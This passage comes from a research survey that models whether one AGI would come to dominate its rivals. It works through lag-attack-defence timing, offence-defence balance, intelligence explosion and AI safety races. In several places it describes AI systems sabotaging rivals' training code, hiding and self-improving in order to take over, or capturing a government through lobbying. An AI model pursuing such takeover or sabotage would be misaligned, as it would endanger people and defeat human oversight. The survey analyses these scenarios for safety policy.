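The three results would not be independent, because the attacker's speed affects all of them, and a fast attacker is likely to beat every rival. Suppose that a single attack time, drawn from the same distribution as before, applies to all three rivals, while their lags and defence times stay independent. The chance of complete victory is then about 45%, so it remains less likely than not. If the rivals also run similar software with similar weaknesses, the chance rises back towards 72%, and having three rivals gives little more protection than having one. On the other hand, the calculation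 assumes that the attacker can fight all three as quickly as one. In practice it would have to divide its resources, which would slow each attack.

How much a larger number of rivals deters the leader also depends on how much the leader wants to win. If leaving its rivals alone is worth only 10, it would still attack six independent rivals, because its chance of beating them all is 0.72⁶, or about 14%.

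Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a system that is certain that it and its rival are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. In the example with an average lag of 20 days, the same uncertainty would halve the 72% chance of victory to 36%. The 4% chance that a follower's attack would succeed adds only 2 percentage points, so the total is at most 38%, which is too low to justify an attack. A system that may be behind also risks being attacked, and a defence protects it whether it is ahead or behind.

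It is hard to tell how much doubt there would be. Developers publish their models' test results, but they also have unreleased models. Wu points out that the leader may not even know about a competitor that works in secret.

### Making domination less likely

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several systems would probably be safer for people than one, and they use the model to look for ways to prevent one system from dominating the others.

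| Measure | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Developers find and repair weaknesses before an AGI appears | Shortens defence time |
| More separate AGI projects | Fills the gaps between competitors, which shortens lags, and adds rivals to defeat |
| Less access to resources such as computing power | Lengthens attack and defence times but not the lag |
| Less information about rivals' strength or position | Makes each system less confident that it would win |
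| AI goals that have a ceiling or give little weight to the distant future | Makes victory less valuable compared with sharing power |
| Trade between systems, and sanctions against attackers | Raises the cost of a failed attack |
| More varied designs | Forces an attacker to plan separately for each rival |

Limiting resources can save the second system, but only if attacks already take longer than defences. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the second system is 51 days behind, the defence is ready on day 101 and the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days, the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, and the leader loses. When attacks are quicker than defences, slowing both by the same proportion never saves the second system.

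Some of these measures could make people less safe overall. More AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking systems, and harder to find and disable any that are built. If designs vary more, a method that aligns one system may fail on another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore unsure whether more projects would be good on balance. They are more confident about making failed attacks worse for the attacker and keeping systems unsure of their position. They think repairing weaknesses in advance would be useful whatever happens to polarity, because it would also protect people against a misaligned system.

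### Where the model is too simple

The gap between two systems stays the same through takeoff only if takeoff takes equally long for both. If the leader's takeoff lasts 60 days and the follower's lasts 30, a leader that starts 20 days earlier finishes 10 days later. A careful leader could fall behind this way because alignment may slow a system down or make it less capable, an effect known in the field as the alignment tax, which a less careful follower would avoid. A follower can also save time by copying what the leader has already shown to work. So the first system to begin takeoff may not be the first that can attack.

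Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also rule out bargaining, even though war is costly and two rational rivals should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They argue that each system would have reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that neither could trust the other to keep its word. If the follower gives up computing power in exchange for peace, the leader becomes stronger and can still attack later. If systems could make binding agreements, a multipolar outcome would be more likely, and the advice to limit information might backfire. Keeping rivals ignorant of each other's strength discourages attacks in the model, but it is a common reason ordinary bargaining fails.

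The contest also has only one round, so it ends if an attack fails, and a completed defence protects its owner for good. Real computer systems need constant repair because every update can introduce new weaknesses, and a leader that fails once could try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts give the leader a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition can also help the defenders, since a failed attack reveals the aggressor and gives the others time to unite.

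A system also has only three possible moves: attack, defend or do something else. A real leader could buy up chips, hire its rivals' best engineers, lobby for regulations that hold them back or spread false research results to waste their time. It may also learn what its rivals are doing and adapt. These options probably favour the leader, since it has more resources and more time to use them.

Finally, the outcome depends entirely on timing, however strong the two sides are. Economists who study conflict usually work with probabilities instead. In one common formula, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the resources the two sides spend on the fight, and in another, on the difference. Suppose the leader spends 10 units and its rival 5. Under the simplest ratio formula, the leader's chance of winning is 10/15, or 67%. If both sides grow tenfold, to 100 and 50, it is still 67%. Under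 a typical difference formula, the same growth could raise the leader's chance from 62% to more than 99%. So if AI progress speeds up equally for everyone, whether this helps the leader depends on which formula is closer to the truth, and nobody has data on fights between AGIs that could settle this.

### How quickly a system could attack or defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model conflict on computer security, where an attacker looks for weaknesses in the defender's software and the defender tries to repair them first. Suppose the software has ten weaknesses and each side has time to find one. The attacker gets in unless both find the same one, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If each side finds nine at random, the attacker's chance is again 90%, because it has probably found the one weakness the defender missed. If both find all ten, the attacker has no chance. More effort on both sides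 can therefore help the defender, but perhaps only once it has found almost everything. Security scholars disagree about whether attack is generally easier than defence.

AI changes both sides of this contest. A developer can use its own AI systems to search for weaknesses. Unlike an outsider, it can also read all of its own source code and disconnect important computers from the Internet. But the first superintelligence might find kinds of weakness that no less capable system would recognise.

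A cyberattack is probably the quickest way to stop a rival. An intruder could delete the rival's model, or make small changes to its training code that damage the next model and are hard to trace. Other methods are much slower. Gaining enough political influence to have competing projects banned could take years, since elections are years apart and legislation is slow. Buying up the world's supply of chips would be very expensive and would alert competitors. If the second system is weeks or months behind the first, these slower methods are unlikely to work before it catches up. Whether one system comes to dominate therefore depends heavily on how secure developers' computers are when the first AGI appears.

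Stopping a bid for domination may also be much quicker than carrying one out, as Wu argues. A scientific discovery takes time to turn into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The leader has to turn its discovery into a means of controlling everyone, while its rivals only need enough power to resist. If Wu is right, a short lead is not enough to dominate. But Wu is generalising from human history, in which the two sides were usually equally intelligent.

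Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives a more technical reason to doubt that a small lead would be enough. To dominate other systems, an AI has to predict what they will do in time to act on it. For many problems, the computation needed grows exponentially with problem size. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much work, a system with a thousand times as much computing power as its rival sees only three moves further. Takahashi concludes that secure dominance requires a lead of several orders of magnitude. He also argues that adding copies has limits, because copies on distant computers that must agree before acting have to wait for each other's signals, which cannot travel faster than light.

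Even so, Takahashi thinks a single system could win by luck, if it briefly gets far ahead by chance and makes its advantage permanent before the others catch up. He compares this to a "frozen accident" in biology, where a chance event becomes fixed and shapes what follows. In the lag-attack-defence model, this would be an unusually long lag at the right time, so a low average lag does not rule out a unipolar outcome.

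### Whether a lead lasts through a slow takeoff

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one actor might come to dominate even in a slow takeoff, which many writers assume would keep power divided. For most of history, he reasoned, being 30 years ahead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. If AI makes progress another 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Companies often have leads of that length. If one of them kept such a lead for a few years of takeoff, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump.

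He later withdrew the central step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that only the leader has, and the time a rival would need to catch up. If the leader has 10 private ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If progress becomes ten times faster and the leader still has 10 private ideas, the rival needs only about five weeks to catch up. The leader would need 100 private ideas to keep a one-year lead.

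Whether a leading AI project can keep its lead depends on where its new ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that drive onto a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with AI projects if each makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret. If the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries and gets the rest from a public pool, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

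Kokotajlo still thought that one actor could come to dominate in a slow takeoff, because a lead of months or a few years could be decisive. He thought that a company responsible for about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a small organisation could take over a large one without defeating it in war. A company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI systems, might use lobbying and activism to take over a government and, with it, the government's army. In discussion he agreed that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research, which would make ideas easier to keep secret than in the past.

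His correction also matters for the lag-attack-defence model, because faster progress can change all three times. Suppose that at today's pace an attack would take 300 days and a defence 200, and the lag is 50 days. The defence is ready on day 250, before the attack, so the outcome is multipolar. Now suppose that more capable AI makes attack and defence ten times faster. If the lag is still 50 days, the attack is ready on day 30 and the defence not until day 70, so the leader wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 5 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and the outcome is multipolar again. Whether faster progress leads to domination therefore depends on whether lags shrink as much as attack and defence times do. They probably will if most ideas become public or leak quickly, but probably won't if each developer keeps its discoveries to itself.

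### Self-improvement and the gap between systems

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to produce a single winner. How far it widens the gap between a leading system and a follower depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the follower's lag. If two systems follow the same path 50 days apart and capability doubles every 120 days, the leader is always about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. With the same lag, the leader is 32 times as capable if capability doubles every 10 days, and more than a thousand times as capable if it doubles every 5 days.

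Capability may not double at a steady rate. If improvements get harder to find and capability rises by the same amount each day, a leader on day 100 has twice the capability of a follower 50 days behind, but only 5% more by day 1,000. If each improvement instead speeds up the next so much that capability heads towards infinity at some date, the ratio between their capabilities grows without limit. In the simplest such case, a leader 50 days ahead is twice as capable as the follower when the leader is 50 days from that date, and eleven times as capable when the leader is five days from it. Real systems would reach physical limits first, and a follower could then catch up unless the leader had already used its advantage.

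The AI systems of the 2020s learn mainly through training, and training a large model from scratch takes months, whereas early writers imagined an AI that rewrites its own code in hours or even seconds. If each generation takes three months and the leader is seven weeks ahead, its rival will reach the leader's current stage before the leader can complete another generation. The leader can improve some things faster, such as the programs that organise its copies' work, and future systems may be able to learn continuously without retraining. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider training time and the cost of computing power for experiments the two main obstacles to very fast progress, but think there may be ways around both.

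A software intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better at improving it further, without additional chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to expect software to improve faster than hardware: developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

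Whether software progress can explode with a fixed number of chips depends partly on how research works. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the conditions from a model of economic growth. In it, φ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders further progress, λ how much is gained from more research effort, and σ how easily thinking can substitute for computing power in research. If substitution is easy (σ above 1), progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it is hard (σ below 1), AI researchers soon run out of computing power for experiments, and progress explodes only if φ alone is greater than 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.8, for example, progress explodes in the first case but not in the second. The second condition is especially demanding, because if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion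 without AI.

The evidence on whether an intelligence explosion would occur is divided. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources spent training it, give reason for doubt because each doubling of computing power reduces the error by only a small fraction. Past software progress may also look steadier than it was, since the field kept adding researchers and chips. Eth and Davidson read the data on algorithms more optimistically and think the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates improvements that let AI do more kinds of research task (capability) from improvements that get more work out of each chip (efficiency). An explosion needs both to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. When he fitted his model to recent trends and ran it many times with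 different plausible inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

If an intelligence explosion starts in several companies a few weeks apart and they all learn from each other, they may remain rivals. But it could remove the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison, because a company whose own AI systems make nearly all its discoveries no longer depends on public research and has less reason to publish or to employ people who might leave for a competitor. Its lead in time would then stop shrinking, and its lead in capability would grow quickly. Computing power could limit how far it gets ahead. At the end of 2025, each leading developer had less than a third of the group's combined computing power. If experiments need many chips, a company with that share can't easily leave the others behind. Its share matters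 less if software alone is enough.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

A system might also come to dominate without a decisive attack, by growing faster than its rivals for long enough. A larger system can earn more, buy more chips and do more research, which makes it larger still. In human organisations, growth eventually causes problems because employees pursue their own interests and information passes slowly through many layers of management. Wu argues that AI would largely avoid these problems because all the parts of a system can share its goals. This is plausible as long as the system's copies keep the same goals.

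The main obstacle to one AI system dominating the others is that its rivals can see it gaining power and join forces against it. European states repeatedly formed coalitions against Napoleonic France, which was stronger than any one of its neighbours. AI systems or their controllers could do the same, and might communicate and agree much faster than governments did. If the leader has 40% of all capability and three rivals have 20% each, the leader is twice as strong as any one rival, but the three together have 60%.

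This protection lasts only while the rivals together are stronger than the leader. If all their capabilities grow at the same rate, it can last indefinitely. If the leader's capability doubles every three months and its rivals' every six, the leader overtakes all three combined in about three and a half months. The rivals would have to notice the danger, agree on who takes the risks and act within that time.

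## How the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have several superintelligences than one, and they explain why with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance the survivor is aligned. If a large population survives, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that about 10% of them are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would have a better chance in the second case, because some of the superintelligences would be on their side.

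The argument assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. It also assumes that the winner of a fight is as likely to be aligned as any other system. The second assumption may make the unipolar outcome look safer than it is, since a system that cares about people might hesitate to launch an attack that endangers them, and so lose to one that doesn't care. The most doubtful premise is that a minority of aligned systems could protect people from the majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining a coalition. But small states usually have something to offer their allies, such as trade or military bases, and humans may have little that a superintelligence needs.

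Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that a long, inconclusive war among AGIs could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AGIs were aligned. They concede that if such wars are likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single system, so their preference for several systems is tentative.

### Three rules for ten systems

One aligned AGI among ten helps only if people can survive with the other nine misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people may survive if a "critical mass" of systems is aligned, but they don't say how large that must be. At one extreme, a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe no matter what the others do, so people would be safe only if every system were aligned. At the other, a single aligned system could protect everyone. In between, safety might require at least half of the systems to be aligned.

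If each of n independent systems is aligned with probability p, the chance that all n are aligned is pⁿ, and the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares one system with ten.

| People are safe if | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only system is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| All ten systems are aligned | close to 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| At least five of ten are aligned | 0.16% | 62% | 99.99% |
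| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | 99.9% | close to 100% |

When each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, going from one system to ten raises the chance of safety from 10% to 65% if one aligned system can protect everyone. If protection requires five aligned systems, the chance of safety with ten systems is only 0.16%. When each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is misaligned, so ten systems are much more dangerous than one if a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe. If the majority decides the outcome, ten are much safer than one, because there is a 99.8% chance that at least six are aligned.

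The size of the critical mass matters even more in a larger population. With a hundred systems, each 10% likely to be aligned, the chance of having at least five aligned systems is about 98%, and the chance of having at least twenty is about 0.2%. Adding systems to a large population makes people safer if each system's chance of being aligned is above the share of systems that must be aligned for safety, and less safe if it is below. The thought experiment therefore supports a large population only if well under a tenth of the systems need to be aligned.

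If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each system has to meet a very high standard. To keep the total risk at 10%, each of ten systems can have only about a 1% chance of being misaligned, and each of a hundred only about 0.1%. These calculations treat each system's chance of misalignment as fixed, but competition between developers may change it.

The same arithmetic can include war. Suppose one aligned system among ten is enough to protect people from the misaligned ones, but having ten systems brings some chance of a war that destroys humanity anyway. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems are still safer than one unless the chance of such a war is above about 85%. If each has a 90% chance of being aligned, a 10% chance of war is enough to make the single system safer. So the case for having many systems as insurance against misalignment weakens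 as alignment improves, because misalignment becomes less likely while the risk of war remains.

### When systems share a fate

Developers train their systems in similar ways, so a hidden flaw in one may be present in all. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that all ten systems share one fate with probability c and are otherwise independent. If each has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the risk is

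0.1c + 0.65(1 − c)

With no correlation, the risk from ten systems is 65%. It falls to 38% when c is 0.5 and to 21% when c is 0.8. When c is 1, the risk is 10% however many systems there are. Correlation also limits how much adding systems can raise the risk. With c at 0.8, going from ten systems to an unlimited number raises it only from 21% to 28%.

If one aligned system can protect everyone, correlation between systems makes people less safe. Suppose each system has a 90% chance of being misaligned. Ten independent systems would have a 35% chance of all being misaligned, but with c at 0.8 the chance rises to 79%, which removes most of the protection from having ten systems. More varied designs would make it harder for one system to disable the rest. Their overall effect on safety is mixed, however, because they raise both the chance that at least one system is aligned and the chance that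 at least one is misaligned.

Real systems are unlikely to be either perfectly alike or fully independent. For example, ten products might come from three base models and inherit their goals. If each base model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one product is misaligned is 27%, the same as for three independent systems.

### How the offence-defence balance selects the rule

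Whether one misaligned system is enough depends mainly on how easy attack is compared with defence. Suppose that stopping an attack takes k times the resources needed to carry it out. There are ten systems with equal resources, and the m misaligned ones pool theirs. The aligned systems can protect people if

10 − m ≥ k × m

If defence takes as many resources as attack (k = 1), at least half of the systems must be aligned. If defence takes more than nine times as many, nine aligned systems cannot stop one misaligned system. If it takes a ninth as many or fewer, one aligned system can hold off nine misaligned ones. The three rules are therefore the same rule with different values of k. Counting systems can mislead because the outcome depends on their resources. If the aligned systems have 95% of the resources, they can protect people as long as defence takes no more than 19 times as many resources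 as attack, however many systems there are.

The ratio k is not fixed, however. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the balance changes when both sides invest more. One of their models counts zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If the software has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one on average, and the attacker (spending A) and the defender (spending D) search independently, the expected number of zero days is

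min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal spending, the attacker can expect 9 zero days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 if each finds 90. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army cannot cover a long border, so the attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap. As both armies grow, the defender fills the gaps, and the attacker loses the benefit of choosing where to strike. Germany avoided France's Maginot Line in 1940 because the fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect the pattern in every kind of conflict, and they think it is unlikely in missile defence.

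Better AI has the same effect as more effort on both sides, because it finds more flaws for the same money. It could therefore help attackers for some years and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws. This favours the defender, because a flaw both sides find is no longer a zero day. But the model leaves out new flaws. Defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Even then, a few remaining flaws could allow a catastrophic attack.

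### Evidence from computer security

Most of the recent evidence on how AI changes the balance between attack and defence comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than any publicly available one. The firms could use it only for defence, and Chinese and Russian firms could not get it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the flaws disclosed by 13 firms with access and 267 Chinese firms. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

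The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk therefore does not claim that Glasswing prevented attacks. It may be too early to tell, because most of the zero days used in those months had probably been developed before the project began. Repairs could also become a bottleneck. By Anthropic's count, the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

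The defenders in this study also had a better model than the attackers, so the study is evidence about a world in which defenders have the more capable systems. That would be the case if the first AGI were aligned and its developer used it for protection. Mosk expects that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative capabilities. If models with published weights stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, defenders do not have long to use their lead.

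Contests between AI agents of similar ability give a less clear result. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment with 23 attack-and-defence contests, in which the defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, which is the relevant test if one intrusion can be catastrophic, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

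Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Martin adds that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Several developers' models broke into real computer systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, which finding every software flaw would not have prevented.

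A repair also protects only those who install it. The security company Qualys found that hackers had begun exploiting 46 of 52 flaws before organisations finished installing the updates, according to Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising*. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise such figures, but slow installation is a well-known problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result on related grounds, arguing that more investment helps defenders only if they actually invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but organisations with old computers and small budgets may not. An aligned superintelligence that found every flaw in a power station's software might still be unable to protect the station if the owner didn't install the repairs.

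Defenders may eventually catch up. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, there were similar fears in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available. Attackers used these tools, but defenders also adopted them to test their own systems. The commentary concludes that automation often does most of its damage before defenders adapt. With ordinary cybercrime, that delay can mean some years of higher losses, but people might not survive it if the attackers were superintelligent.

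### Biology and other fields

Computer security may give too hopeful a picture, because a developer can patch a software flaw within days and copy the patch to every machine, whereas human bodies are all vulnerable to the same diseases and change slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study found that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may increase this advantage.

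Superior resources may not help in such a field. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable model for predicting protein structures may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. The defender's advantage could also vanish if AI performance in some field reaches a ceiling, because followers would catch up with the leader. The outcome would then depend on whether the capability itself favours offence or defence.

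People who want few AGI projects often argue that attackers generally have the advantage when human extinction is at stake, because humans die easily and an attacker could gain power just by threatening a few key people. Their opponents reply that biotechnology is an unusual case, and that in most other fields an aligned system of similar strength could stop an attack. But an attacker can choose its method, so aligned systems that could win every cyberwar would still fail to protect people if a misaligned one could release an engineered pandemic that they could not contain. Which rule applies therefore depends most on whichever potentially catastrophic field most favours attackers.

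This also makes a single verdict on the offence-defence balance less useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to how likely actors are to attack, how much damage they do or how difficult an attack is, and that these can change separately. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier and worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter attacks and any war is large. When offence is much easier, wars are likely but smaller and quicker. A quick war could still be catastrophic if it permanently disempowered humanity, an outcome very different from the wars between states in the model.

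### When every system obeys and one controller is malicious

Even perfectly obedient AI systems could cause a catastrophe if one of their controllers wanted it. The risk then depends on the number of controllers. Suppose each controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to use AI for mass destruction or a violent takeover. The chance that at least one is willing is about 1% with ten controllers, 63% with a thousand, and nearly 100% with a million. A willing controller would cause a catastrophe only if the others could not stop the attack.

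In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal describes a scenario where a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Large organisations do most of the frontier work, but small teams can soon reproduce their results with far fewer resources. Researchers tend to publish, and secretive companies may find it harder to recruit. Bergal also doubts that AI organisations could keep their software from a determined and well-funded thief. If individuals gain access to much more computing power, and unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, the number of people who could cause a disaster might rise suddenly. In a variant of this scenario, safe AGI comes first but does not have enough of a defensive advantage to protect people from the unsafe systems that soon follow.

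Bergal's scenario includes accidents as well as malice, but other writers reach a similar conclusion while assuming that developers solve alignment. They expect the first AGIs to follow their controllers' orders, because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. The first controller could try to prevent others from building AGI, but in a slow takeoff this would require sabotaging rival projects and monitoring the world for new ones, at the risk of nuclear war. If no one is willing to try, the number of controllers grows until one of them tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Each controller may then prefer to strike first, because the others might be planning to.

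Critics of this argument object that if one of many AGIs could succeed in a surprise attack, the first AGI should have found it even easier to stop the others from appearing. A defender can answer that stopping them might be possible but so dangerous that a cautious controller would put it off, and someone less cautious could then become able to attack. Another objection is that a superintelligent adviser would warn its controller that striking first was likely to end in disaster for everyone. This warning should restrain controllers who want to survive and have a peaceful alternative, but not those who are willing to die or have good reason to expect to win.

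Developers can reduce the danger by training their models to refuse destructive orders. A malicious customer then has to get around the refusals, so the developer's intentions and security matter more than the number of customers. This protection is weak for models with published weights, because a malicious user can retrain them to comply.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some reassurance, since nine states have them and none has used them in war since 1945. More possible retaliators might strengthen deterrence. But deterrence works only if the victims can identify the attacker and strike back, and an AGI that builds up its strength in hiding could prevent both. Small annual risks also add up. If each of nine controllers had an independent 0.1% chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attack over fifty years would be 36%. With a thousand controllers,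 the chance would be 63% in the first year.

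## How the number of competing developers affects their care over safety

An AI system's chance of being misaligned depends partly on how much time its developer spends testing and correcting it, and a developer with close rivals may decide it has little time to spare. More developers could therefore make each system more dangerous, as well as increasing the number of systems that might fail. If competition doubled each system's chance of being misaligned from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one misaligned system among ten independent ones would rise from just under 10% to 18%.

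### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work on this question starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

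A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by raising its capability by half the full range.

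In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. At equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own level. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

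- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team therefore gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ / (en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

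Cutting a corner raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so its carelessness is less likely to turn a win into a disaster. With µ at 2 and enmity, e, at 1, two teams take every precaution, while the risk of disaster is 33% with three teams, 60% with five and 80% with ten. If enmity is only 0.5, up to four teams take every precaution, and the risk is 20% with five and 60% with ten. Adding teams makes no difference until their number, n, exceeds µ/e, and after that it always raises the risk.

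### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if each knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
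| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

In this model, the outcome is always safest when the teams are ignorant. In this case, ignorance makes a large difference with two teams but almost none with ten, because ten teams take few precautions whatever they know.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. Each team sets its safety at its capability divided by en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Adding teams increases the divisor, so each team is less careful. But it also makes the winner likely to be more capable, and a very capable team has less need to cut corners. This is the only case in which more teams can reduce the danger, and it requires capability to matter much more than cutting corners (a high µ). With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk if µ is below about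 3.8 and lowers it if µ is higher. Even then, the benefit disappears if enough teams join. With µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams, 1.3% with five, 10% with nine and 55% with twenty.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader chooses safety s and has a lead of Δ, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between teams. These two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk. More teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the lead. The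 average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so when µ is 2 it shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.18 with ten.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that lowering enmity always helps and that merging teams usually does. Their model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but in practice some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a system that follows instructions. The model also gives each new team its own capability, whereas a real newcomer may hire its staff and rent its chips from the same limited supply as everyone else. The conclusion may still hold when resources are shared. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and others have shown that splitting an industry with a fixed pool of resources into more parts shifts those resources towards speed.

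Most later models have only two players, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as standard for this kind of race. These models can show that factors other than the number of developers matter, but they do not test the effect of that number.

One of them is by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker side a chance. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety), the first wins with probability

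exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. When m is close to zero, the outcome is mostly luck. Neither state then gains much by neglecting safety, so both take full precautions. As m increases, the race usually becomes more dangerous.

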